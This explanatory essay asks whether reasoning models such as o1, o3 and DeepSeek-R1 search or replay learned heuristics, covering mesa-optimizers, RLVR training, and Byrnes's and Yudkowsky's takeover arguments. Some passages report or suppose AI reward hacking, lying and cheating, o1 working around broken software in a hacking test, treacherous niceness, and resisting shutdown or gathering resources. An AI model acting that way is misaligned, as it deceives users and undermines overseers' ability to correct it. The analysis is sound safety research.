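# Do reasoning models search? Long chains of thought, learned heuristics and the pursuit of outcomes

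## Search, learned heuristics and the pursuit of outcomes

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. Developers train it to do this with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. Later ones include OpenAI's o3 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These models are much better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, and they generally improve further when they are allowed to write more.

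Researchers have disagreed about what a model's chain of thought is. It may be search, in which the model generates options for the problem in front of it, scores them and discards the poor ones. Or it may be the replay of habits fixed in training that only look like search on the page. Researchers also disagree about what the reasoning leads to. Some have long predicted that a sufficiently capable AI would choose its actions for their effects on the world, and would resist being switched off, or gather resources, wherever that helped it achieve those effects. If longer reasoning pushes models in that direction, every increase in thinking time carries a risk. But longer reasoning may only make models better at maths problems.

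### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model takes a sequence of tokens and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. A program draws one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

A forward pass is one such calculation, from text to probabilities. The numbers that represent the text go through a fixed series of layers once, in one direction, and a hard question gets no more layers than an easy one. A procedure that involves trying something, checking the result and trying again must therefore either fit within those layers or spread over several passes.

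A chain of thought is the intermediate text, or trace, that a model writes before its answer. It spreads the computation over several passes through the model. Each token of the trace becomes input to all later passes, so the text serves as working memory and the number of steps is no longer fixed. Earlier models wrote short traces when a user asked them to reason step by step, whereas reasoning models write long ones without prompting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results*, an early test of o1 on abstract puzzles, describes the difference as extra time to generate and refine reasoning tokens before the final answer.

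In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a person or program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is called the reward, and for reasoning models it often comes from a program that checks the final answer. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) argues against taking the word "reward" to mean something the trained system seeks. In modern methods, the reward controls how strongly each attempt changes the parameters. This does not show that the trained system seeks reward, or seeks anything, which would need separate evidence about the finished model.

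Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. An operator can increase it by letting the model write a longer trace, or by letting it answer many times and choosing among the answers. OpenAI did both on the AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematics students. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 exams. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000 attempts. Single-attempt accuracy also rose with thinking time, but OpenAI plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount.

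### Direct and amortized optimization

The contrast between search and habit has a more exact form. Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, distinguished two ways in which a system can arrive at a good response. Direct optimization works out the best response afresh for each new situation. Write x for the problem, y for a possible response and U(x, y) for a score of how well y answers x. The system then computes

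y⋆(x) = argmax_y U(x, y)

where argmax_y picks out the y with the highest score. It does this at the moment of decision, and again from the start when the next x arrives. The main method is online search, in which the system generates candidates, scores them and keeps the best. Millidge's stock example is Monte Carlo tree search, by which a game program plays out many continuations of the current position and spends more effort on the promising ones. OpenAI's selection from 1,000 attempts is a cruder case of the same thing.

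Amortized optimization does the work beforehand. Someone collects a dataset D of problems with good solutions, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and fits the parameters φ of a function f, usually a neural network, to it:

φ⋆ = argmin_φ E_D[ L(y, f_φ(x)) ]

Here L measures how far the function's output is from the known solution, and E_D is the average over the dataset. After fitting, φ is fixed, and the system answers a new problem by evaluating f_φ(x). This expression does not contain the score U, and the system does not compare alternatives. A learned heuristic is a response produced this way.

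Amortizing computation means spreading it over many problems. Training a network takes a lot of computation, but each answer afterwards takes almost none. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes a network, trained on images of handwritten digits, that solved a batch of 1,024 optimization problems in 0.4 milliseconds. Solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

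The function can be trained without a dataset of solutions. In *Amortized Optimization*, Rui Shu (2017) formulated training as sampling many problems and fitting φ so that the function's own outputs score well on average, which in the notation above is argmax_φ E[ U(x, f_φ(x)) ]. Amos also counts the learned policies of reinforcement learning (a policy is a rule from situations to actions) as amortization. Reasoning models are trained by scoring their attempts, not by giving them solutions to copy, but the result is still a fitted function that chooses every token. Each choice of token is therefore amortized, and the open question is whether thousands of tokens in a row can add up to a search.

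The Game of 24 shows the difference. A player gets four numbers, such as 12, 13, 2 and 8, and must reach 24 with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once. Because a solution is built one operation at a time, *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) and several earlier papers use the game to model reasoning as search over partial solutions.

Enumerating every possible expression takes no skill. The four numbers have 4! = 24 orders, and each of the three gaps between them takes one of four operations, giving 4³ = 64 choices. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) multiplies these to get 1,536 combinations. Brackets can group four numbers in five ways, so the full count is 4! × 4³ × 5 = 7,680 expressions, many of them duplicates such as 2 + 13 and 13 + 2. A computer can check them all in a moment and find 8 × (2 + 13 − 12) = 24.

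A practised player instead sees the 8, remembers that 24 = 8 × 3, and checks only whether 12, 13 and 2 can make 3. That leaves 3! × 4² × 2 = 192 expressions, and she will probably notice that 13 − 12 = 1 before she has tried more than a couple. With enough practice, she might see the whole answer at once without comparing any alternatives.

A chain of thought for making 24 from 2, 8, 12 and 13 might run as follows. 12 × 2 is already 24, but 13 and 8 are left over and do not cancel. 12 × 8 is 96, which would need a 4 from 13 and 2, and there is none. 13 − 12 is 1, adding 2 gives 3, and 3 × 8 is 24. As written, this is a search through three candidates, two of which are checked and dropped. Habit probably suggested the candidates, and the checks determined which one was kept. But a model could produce the same text if it had recognised the answer at once and had learned in training to write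 out a few dead ends first.

Programmers can also put the search outside the model, which makes it explicit. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao and colleagues (2023) had a language model propose next operations and label each resulting set of numbers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" according to whether it could reach 24. An ordinary program kept the five best candidates at each of the three steps. The model relied on learned heuristics to propose and label candidates, but the program compared them anew in every game.

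Millidge drew several consequences from the distinction, including what each kind of optimizer would do with unlimited computing power. A direct optimizer would find the best solution there is, while an amortized one would converge on the probabilities that an ideal statistician would assign to solutions after seeing the dataset. If the data contain no solutions of some kind, more computing power will not supply them. For example, the way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which has a fraction as an intermediate step. Enumeration finds this solution as easily as any other, but a function fitted only to games with whole-number steps might never produce it.

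The two kinds of optimizer also differ in how they behave outside the training data. With enough compute, a direct optimizer can do things arbitrarily unlike anything it did before, because its past behaviour doesn't constrain its next calculation. An amortized system depends on how well its fitted function generalizes, and Millidge expected it to behave in new situations much as it had in old ones. Amortized systems also need more data. A tree-search chess program needs the rules and a great deal of compute, whereas an amortized player has to see millions of games. But search does badly when there are very many possible actions, or when chance and hidden information make the future hard to predict, which is the case in most situations outside board games.

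Search and learned heuristics are less distinct in practice than in theory. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searches through future positions, but it uses a trained network to select which moves to consider and a learned estimate of the outcome instead of playing each line to the end. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a Google DeepMind study of chess, reports that strong chess engines work in a similar way. The engine Stockfish 16 trains its evaluation network on position values computed by an earlier version of Stockfish. People also combine planning with habit. Millidge cites cognitive science research which found that people fall back on habit when a task is familiar or they are under mental load, and can plan when a task is new and they have the energy. People switch between the two as the task requires, while AlphaGo-type programs use learned heuristics at the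 same fixed points every time.

For this reason DragonGod (2023), in *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, preferred to treat direct and amortized optimization as ends of a spectrum. Amos uses the term "semi-amortized" for models between these ends that use the objective while answering, for instance by improving a learned guess over a few steps. A trace that begins with a guess and then tests it would fit this description.

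### Optimizers that arise in training

A fitted function could also contain a search procedure that nobody put there. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced terms for this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of outputs, plans, strategies or the like for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training algorithms are optimizers by this definition, since they search through settings of a network's parameters. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it searches by is its mesa-objective. Programmers write the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective happened to yield good scores in training.

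Whether a system counts as an optimiser depends on whether it searches internally, not on its outward behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but does no searching, because its designer did that. In another example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned the objective "reach a door" or the objective "reach something red", and its behaviour in training is consistent with both. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second objective would navigate just as skilfully, but to a red object instead of a door.

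Millidge used the earlier distinction to ask whether amortized training tends to build a direct optimizer inside the function it fits. He thought a single forward pass was poorly suited to direct optimization because it has a fixed length and cannot branch or repeat. He saw search across many passes, with the written tokens carrying information forward, as a separate possibility, and described chain-of-thought prompting as drawing out a very basic kind of planning. One commenter on the post disputed his view of single passes, arguing that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs and that feedforward networks can compute a very large range of functions.

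### Three questions to keep apart

The 2019 definition of an optimizer is broad. It includes a network that searches through arithmetic expressions for one equal to 24, as well as a network that searches through plans for one that would keep the network running. The fears about AI concern the second kind.

**Does the model search over answers?** Here the options are reasoning steps or solutions, scored by whether they look correct. Two papers from 2026 point in opposite directions. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained on written versions of the procedures that programs used to solve various puzzles. For cryptarithms, arithmetic puzzles with symbols in place of digits, the program guessed, hit a contradiction and backed up. It solved 71% of them. The model solved between 1% and 7% across eleven ways of writing out the reasoning,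 and reinforcement learning did not help. The winning entry in the competition that set the puzzles had its model memorize a catalogue of candidates and check them, with no search in the trace. The paper's explanation is that nothing in the structure of a cryptarithm guides the search, so a model has no genuine step-by-step derivation to imitate. This result comes from a modest model and one type of puzzle. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* studies models that pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly instead of writing words. These models settled on a quick approximate answer, then checked it and sometimes abandoned it, though neither their design nor their training objective called for that. Because they are a different kind of system, extending the result to written chains of thought is a conjecture.

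A model searches over outcomes when its options are actions and it scores them by their predicted effect on the world. In this field, a system that chooses this way is called consequentialist, a label unrelated to the ethical theory. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, describes such a system as one that has desires about what happens in the future and searches for actions that would fulfil them. A reasoning trace can contain proposals, checks and rejections whether the model is searching over reasoning steps or over outcomes. A model considering three ways to finish a proof may write sentences very similar to those of a model considering three ways to get a blocked payment through. The difference is whether the model checks that a step is valid or predicts what will happen if it takes an action.

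A system that searches may not have a goal that stays the same across tasks. An assistant might choose its actions by their effects but take its goal from each new request. Such search is retargetable, meaning that someone can change the goal without changing the rest of the system. The classic worries depend on a goal that persists across tasks, so that avoiding shutdown or gaining resources would be useful in all of them. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but they conceded in a footnote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. A set of learned heuristics could steadily push toward one outcome without comparing any plans.

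A theorem prover, a program that looks for formal proofs, shows that a system can search without pursuing outcomes in the world. It may try millions of proof steps and discard nearly all of them, so it certainly searches over answers. But it does not predict how its proof will affect anyone. Its goal is to prove the theorem it was given, and that goal does not carry over to the next proof. Chess programs are a slightly harder case because they choose moves for their consequences, though only for consequences on the board. In the discussion under Abram Demski's *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), one commenter called chess a "bounded, mathematically described universe" in which any drive for power stays contained. The commenter contrasted chess programs with language models, which interact with the real world far more, so that a comparable skill at planning could be a concern in them.

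### Why o1 reopened the argument

For some years language models had looked like a counterexample to the older picture of dangerous AI, in which a machine is capable because it searches for plans. *LLMs as a planning overhang* describes systems that were better than most people at many things but had no goals they were trying to maximise. Some observers took this as evidence against the risk, though the essay does not. In *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, Cal Newport argued that models like GPT-4 could never truly plan at any size because they are static and feedforward, an argument that holds better for one forward pass than for a long chain of them. Turner thought it implausible that developers would get a scheming AI just by enlarging networks, training them on text and adding light reinforcement learning from human ratings, but he explicitly excluded systems deliberately trained to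 be agentic and autonomous. OpenAI then used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1, which it said learns to try a different approach when the current one isn't working, and this sounded like search. Demski argued that the new method brought back the old danger, in which developers have to specify an AI's values exactly right, and that it also made the written reasoning a less reliable guide to how the model reaches its answers. Others in the same discussion thought that a model trained to reason out loud might be safer than the alternatives, provided that its reasoning stayed faithful under training, because people could then read it and notice when the model's goals had gone wrong.

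## How reasoning models are trained and run

Search in a reasoning model could happen in three places. An outside program could call the model many times and choose among its outputs. The model could search in its written trace by proposing and rejecting options. Or the network's layers could compare options within a forward pass, leaving no sign of it in the text. A published design shows whether there is an outside program. Whether the model searches in its trace or its layers has to be inferred, because for those the design shows only what the training rewarded.

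### Training on checked answers

Developers train reasoning models mainly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by Daya Guo, Dejian Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek, gives a detailed public account of two such models, R1-Zero and R1. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text. R1-Zero went straight from there to reinforcement learning, so its training history is simpler.

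Each training step uses 32 questions from fields such as maths and programming. A fixed prompt tells the model to put its reasoning in one marked block and its answer in another, but not how to reason. The model then writes 16 attempts at each question, which differ because each token is sampled at random. A program compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, and runs submitted code against test cases. An attempt earns one reward for being correct and another for using the two blocks properly.

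The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compares the attempts at one question with each other. If attempt i received reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a Game of 24 problem and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The reward for format makes no difference if all eight attempts follow the format, since adding the same amount to every reward leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

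A correct attempt earns a larger advantage when fewer of the others are correct. If only one of the eight attempts were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, whereas with seven correct each would get only +0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The method therefore needs a base model that already guesses right some of the time, as Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, stressed in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*. DeepSeek's early trials fit his point. Two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, became repetitive as their responses grew and made no meaningful progress on the AIME maths exam.

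The last step changes the model's parameters so as to increase

J = average over i of min( ρ_i A_i , clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D

Here ρ_i is the probability of attempt i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Increasing J makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. The clip function limits ρ_i to a range around 1, which removes the gain from changing any attempt's probability too much in one update. D measures how much the model differs from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. DeepSeek repeated the cycle for 10,400 steps, generating about 5.3 million attempts in total.

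The advantage A_i is the same for every token in attempt i, so every token of a correct attempt in the example gets +1.73. If the trace tried 12 × 2 and 12 × 8 before finding 3 × 8, training reinforces the two dead ends as strongly as the solution. The only comparison is between whole attempts, and it happens only during training. No program scores individual reasoning steps, builds a tree of partial solutions or compares two ways of continuing from the same point.

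Training on outcomes alone can affect how a model reasons. Kambhampati concluded that it is strange to train this way and "delude yourself that it learned something about the process". He is right about any single attempt, but over millions of attempts, a habit such as rechecking the arithmetic is reinforced overall if it occurs more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones. Scoring outcomes can therefore favour useful checking that nobody scored, as well as phrases that merely tend to accompany correct answers.

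### How self-checking appeared in R1-Zero

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward gave no credit for length. DeepSeek's researchers also counted how often the model used ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". By the end of training, the count had risen five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In one trace from the middle of training, the model stops partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, writes that it has had an "aha moment", and starts again from the original equation.

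The researchers took the surge in "wait" as a sign that reinforcement learning had led the model to work out its own strategies. Some details in *DeepSeek-R1* weaken this evidence. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and response length and accuracy both jumped. The surge came at about the same time, so part of it may have come from having more room to write. Longer responses also contain more words of every kind, and counting words doesn't show whether a check changed the answer or was written out of habit.

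The base model had also been trained on written reasoning, including a great deal of mathematics and code and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers thought this helped the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. To check whether the method depended on text from earlier reasoning models, they applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before o1. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary chat version. Reinforcement learning can thus raise accuracy without o1 traces to imitate, though researchers still dispute whether it adds abilities that the base model lacked.

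DeepSeek trained R1, the model it released for general use, on examples of reasoning as well as by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek started R1's training with thousands of examples written in a conversational style and rewarded the model for staying in one language. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the model generate many solutions, kept about 600,000 correct ones, added 200,000 examples of other tasks and trained on the whole set before a second stage of reinforcement learning. The chatty, first-person tone of R1's traces is therefore partly a design choice, and evidence that backtracking arose without examples has to come from R1-Zero.

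R1 also learned to write more when a problem is harder. It used fewer than 100 tokens for 1 + 1, fewer than 7,000 for the easier problems in a set of 2024 maths competitions, and more than 18,000 for the hardest. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the later version in Nature, contrasts this with methods such as Monte Carlo tree search, which do not adjust their computation to the problem's difficulty. A model that searched in its trace would write more on hard problems because they take more tries, but so would a model that had only learned to give long answers to problems that look hard.

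### DeepSeek's attempt to build search in

DeepSeek tried to add a search procedure. As in AlphaGo, its researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, prompting the model to divide its answers into marked steps and exploring possible sequences of those steps. A value model, a second network that estimates how promising a partial solution is, guided the search. The researchers then trained both networks on the solutions they found, hoping to improve the search in the next round.

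Tree search could improve answers when the researchers already had a good value model, but they could not reproduce the cycle of repeated improvement that had made AlphaGo so strong, for two reasons. First, a chess position offers a few dozen legal moves, while a piece of text can be continued in vastly more ways. The researchers capped how far the search could expand each point in the tree, and it then tended to settle on a solution that was better than similar ones but not good enough. Second, the value model guides every step of the search and is hard to train for text.

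The team also tried a process reward model, a network that scores each reasoning step instead of the final answer. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether a given step is right, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labelling was too slow. Using a learned scorer also encourages reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without being good. The scorer was useful for ranking finished answers, but it didn't help enough in training to justify the extra computation. R1 reached its results without either method, though the researchers warned that their failed attempts don't prove the two methods can't work.

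### What OpenAI disclosed about o1 and o3

OpenAI published much less. In the o1 system card, a safety document, OpenAI (2024) said it trained the o1 series with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason in a chain of thought. The company showed a few complete traces and hid the rest from users. The blogger leehanchung (2024) recorded that, before the release, people guessed that the model would run tree of thoughts, Monte Carlo tree search or some other search algorithm. An OpenAI researcher then said in an online Q&A that o1 was a single model and not a system.

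Nathan Lambert, who led work on the later stages of model training at the research institute AI2, initially guessed that o1 generated several candidates for each reasoning step, rated them itself and continued from the best. He gave two reasons in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*. First, the traces contained expressions of doubt and changes of direction that he had not seen in ordinary text generation. Second, OpenAI had published a chart of accuracy against test-time compute, which he thought implied that OpenAI could control that compute through a setting such as the number of candidates per step.

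By December, Lambert had changed his mind. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* sets out how a company could build o1 with no search at test time and no scores for individual steps. Lambert argued that OpenAI could have made its chart without being able to control how much compute the model used on each answer. It could have sampled many answers to every question, sorted them by length and plotted the accuracy of each group. To explain the traces, he pointed to Tulu 3, a model his own team had trained with RLVR for longer than was useful, which began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer. He now thought the search in o1 took place during training, in the loose sense that reinforcement learning tries out many behaviours and keeps those that earn reward.

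A remark by Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, supports this version. *o1 a technical primer* reports him saying that the team was planning ways to get o1 to correct itself and backtrack when they saw the model "figuring [it] out on its own". A commenter on the primer cautioned against reading much into single sentences from a company's announcement, since their purpose is marketing.

OpenAI's o3 revived the tree-search theory. A preview version scored 75.7% on a set of abstract puzzles on which GPT-4o had scored about 5%. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), François Chollet, who created the puzzles, speculated that o3 searches through possible chains of thought while a second model judges the candidates, in a way not too different from AlphaZero, the game-playing successor to AlphaGo. He thought this search explained why a single puzzle could take tens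 of millions of tokens.

The number of samples is a simpler explanation for the token counts on the same page. ARC Prize ran o3 at two settings, with 6 samples per puzzle and with 1,024. On the 100 private puzzles, the runs used 33.5 million and 5.7 billion tokens, about 56,000 per sample in both cases. On the 400 public puzzles, tokens per sample fell from about 46,000 to 23,000. The extra computation produced more samples without making them longer, and a thousand long chains of thought add up to tens of millions of tokens per puzzle. The figures do not show how OpenAI combined the samples. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released was a different version from the one tested.

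These runs also show that raising accuracy took a lot of compute in 2024. The higher setting used about 172 times as much compute as the lower one and raised the score on the private puzzles from 75.7% to 87.5%, or roughly 1.6 percentage points for each doubling of compute.

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. R1 reached that level with a plain chain of thought trained on outcomes, so a hidden tree search isn't needed to explain o1's performance. This does not prove that OpenAI used the same method.

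### Search in an outside program

Wolfe's *Demystifying Reasoning Models* notes that users of OpenAI's o3-mini can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, which changes how much the model writes in a single trace. If an operator asks for several traces instead, something outside the model has to combine them, and how it combines them determines whether the process counts as search.

Majority voting takes the most common final answer from repeated attempts at a problem. It raised R1's AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7% with 64 attempts per problem, but GPT-4o's only from 9.3% to 13.4%. DeepSeek's researchers explained the smaller gain by noting that the attempts are independent, so a model that cannot correct itself mostly repeats its mistakes. Voting generates alternatives but doesn't score them by quality, so it narrowly fails to qualify as search under Millidge's distinction.

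Best-of-n sampling is search by design. The operator generates n answers, a verifier scores each one, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The verifier may be a set of tests for computer code or a trained network, like the one that chose among o1's 1,000 attempts. The method can't return a correct answer unless at least one attempt contains it. For R1, the probability that at least one of 64 attempts is correct, written pass@64, was 90.0% on the AIME. That is equivalent to 27 problems on a 30-problem exam. The vote got 26, so a perfect verifier would have gained only one more.

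Tree of thoughts and beam search are also search by construction. In tree of thoughts, a program drops weak partial solutions before the model finishes them. Beam search is the general name for keeping a fixed number of the best partial solutions at every step. Teams of parallel agents, which are copies of a model that work at the same time and can use tools, are harder to classify. If each copy does a different part of a job, the team is dividing labour. This becomes search when several copies attempt the same part and a coordinator keeps the best result.

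Results from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, show how the two approaches can replace each other. OpenAI trained a version of o1 for the contest and paired it with an elaborate selection program. The model wrote thousands of candidate solutions, and the program picked 50 per problem using the contest's public tests, further tests written by the model, and a learned score. These submissions scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for submissions picked at random. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, the model scored 362 points without any selection. This was above the gold medal threshold, so the model could already write the solutions, and the difficulty was in recognising them.

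o3 passed the gold threshold on the same problems with only 50 submissions. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's account of the two systems, reports that o3 sampled 1,000 solutions per problem where the o1 version had sampled 10,000 for each part of a problem, and that it chose among them in a much simpler way. In its traces, o3 would write a brute-force program, one that is slow but easy to get right, and compare its output with that of the faster program it meant to submit. Nobody had programmed this check. The researchers judged it "a more than adequate replacement" for the earlier selection machinery. A comparison that engineers had once run from outside now took place in the model's own working, although some sampling and selection remained.

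Developers still use outside search. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, describe a method from the chip company NVIDIA that generates many programs, groups those that behave alike, ranks them and submits from the groups in turn. With gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, it reached gold level on the 2025 contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (September 2026) presented a system for the 2025 and 2026 contests that combines the two approaches. Its developers trained models by reinforcement learning on whether their code ran correctly, then used a procedure named GenCorrect to refine the solutions over several rounds at test time. They also noted that existing systems are often closed. Outsiders usually cannot tell how much of a closed model's reported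 score came from one long trace and how much from a program choosing among many.

### What training may have produced

R1-Zero's design has no outside program, built-in tree or step-by-step score, but the model could still have learned to carry out a search in its trace. Training rewards any procedure that finds more correct answers, such as generating options and testing them. DeepSeek's researchers describe the effect of their training as "enhanced in-context search abilities", and *o1 a technical primer* calls it implicit search. Kambhampati, who knew the same design, doubted that the tokens correspond to a step-by-step solution at all.

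A model may also write reversals because it was trained on texts constructed to contain them. The primer reports a conjecture by the writer Gwern that a developer could take a wrong solution, insert a phrase such as "wait, that's wrong" at a random point, add more failures and finish with a correct solution. A model trained on such texts would write convincing backtracking. The primer calls this unlikely for o1, given Brown's remark. Lambert, although he argued against search, suspected that OpenAI had used other language models to find where a failed trace went wrong and write a better continuation.

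DeepSeek trained smaller models from other companies to copy the 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1, without using reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, compared with 47.0% for a base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning. In Millidge's terms, this copying is the plainest form of amortized optimization. But some of the copied solutions contained proposals, checks and reversals, so the smaller model may have learned to search by copying them, or may have learned only to write as if it were searching.

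## Arguments about whether longer reasoning makes a model pursue outcomes

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would take over the world and leave nothing that people value. Steven Byrnes counts himself in the same camp. Applied to reasoning models, the pessimists' argument has four steps:

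1. Solving a hard and novel problem requires exploring options and predicting their results.
2. Training that rewards success favours a general method for doing this.
3. A general method can serve any goal, including goals its developers did not intend.
4. So the more a model reasons, the more it will choose actions for their effects on the world.

Yudkowsky applied this thinking to o1 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. During a test, o1 had worked around broken software to win a hacking challenge that should have been unwinnable. Yudkowsky claimed that any equally simple version of o1 that could answer difficult questions by trying, reflecting and backing up would also fight its way past such an obstacle. "It's all just general intelligence at work," he wrote. If he is right, search over answers and search over outcomes are the same ability, so developers can't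 train a model to do the first without also getting the second.

### Whether hard problems require consequentialism

Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) gives the fullest defence of the first step. Suppose an AI founds and runs innovative companies for years, or invents new scientific paradigms. Random actions would almost never achieve this, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI chooses actions for their effects, which is consequentialism, or it has learned to predict what a skilled human would do and does that, which is imitation. He credits imitation with almost all the abilities of current language models, and with their mostly decent behaviour, since the people they imitate are mostly not ruthless.

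Byrnes expects imitation to reach a limit, and he explained why in the comments with a thought experiment. He imagines millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented language, science and industry without anyone supplying training data. To do the same, the models would need a way to choose which of their new ideas to keep, and errors would compound if they kept whatever seemed right. Byrnes claims that the selection has to be based on consequences, and that over the centuries it would dilute what the models had learned from human text. He concludes that either language models will stay close to their data and another kind of AI will overtake them, or developers will find a way to give them the full power of consequentialism. He expects ruthlessness by default in both cases.

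One commenter objected that a good enough imitator would also imitate the way people learn and invent. That process is consequentialist in people too, but their social instincts keep it from being ruthless, and a model might copy those instincts as well. Byrnes replied that models can imitate a person before or after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but can't imitate the change that month produces. He thought a model trained on a thousand students' diaries would learn category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of an unrelated new subject.

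The thought experiment is a good argument that open-ended progress needs some test of new ideas, but it doesn't show what the test must measure. A model can use a proof checker as the test and prove theorems found in no human text. Byrnes would probably call this consequentialism in a narrow domain, and he doesn't object to ruthless AIs that play chess or design chips. Running a company is different because no program can check a business plan in advance, so the test is what happens when someone carries it out. The first step of the argument therefore holds better for tasks like running a company than for hard problems in general. Even great success at mathematics is mainly evidence of search over answers.

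### What rewarding success selects for

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) divides a model's behaviour into three kinds: niceness that lasts, niceness that would turn to betrayal if a good opportunity came, and behaviour that is incoherent or bad-tempered. He expects learning to predict human text to produce much more of the lasting niceness than the treacherous kind, since nice behaviour in that text is rarely a pretence. He expects training on human ratings to then remove most of the incoherence. The two kinds of niceness look the same to a rater, so he expects this training to leave their ratio unchanged.

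RLVR selects for succeeding at tasks by any means, and Byrnes expects it to increase the treacherous share. He compares this to an exchange rate, with developers accepting a larger treacherous share in return for more competence. They can improve the rate by fixing training tasks that reward cheating, but he does not know whether they can avoid the increase entirely. His charts of these proportions are schematic. His evidence for the increase from RLVR is his general argument and reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

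He also thought that the effect on existing models was limited, and gave some admittedly invented numbers to show why. Suppose the task is to write a difficult proof. A network with random parameters might succeed with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. After pretraining, meaning the initial training on text, the probability might be 0.1%. Training on human or AI feedback might raise it to 1%, and RLVR to 30%. If one bit stands for a doubling of the probability, the stages contribute

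- pretraining: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 bits
- feedback: log₂(0.01 / 0.001) ≈ 3.3 bits
- RLVR: log₂(0.30 / 0.01) ≈ 4.9 bits

Pretraining thus accounts for about 95% of the work in this example, a little less than the 99% that Byrnes claims for current models. He concludes that later training mostly promotes some behaviour patterns learned in pretraining over others and seldom builds new ones. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) has a section on RLVR as a "thin layer" of consequentialism.

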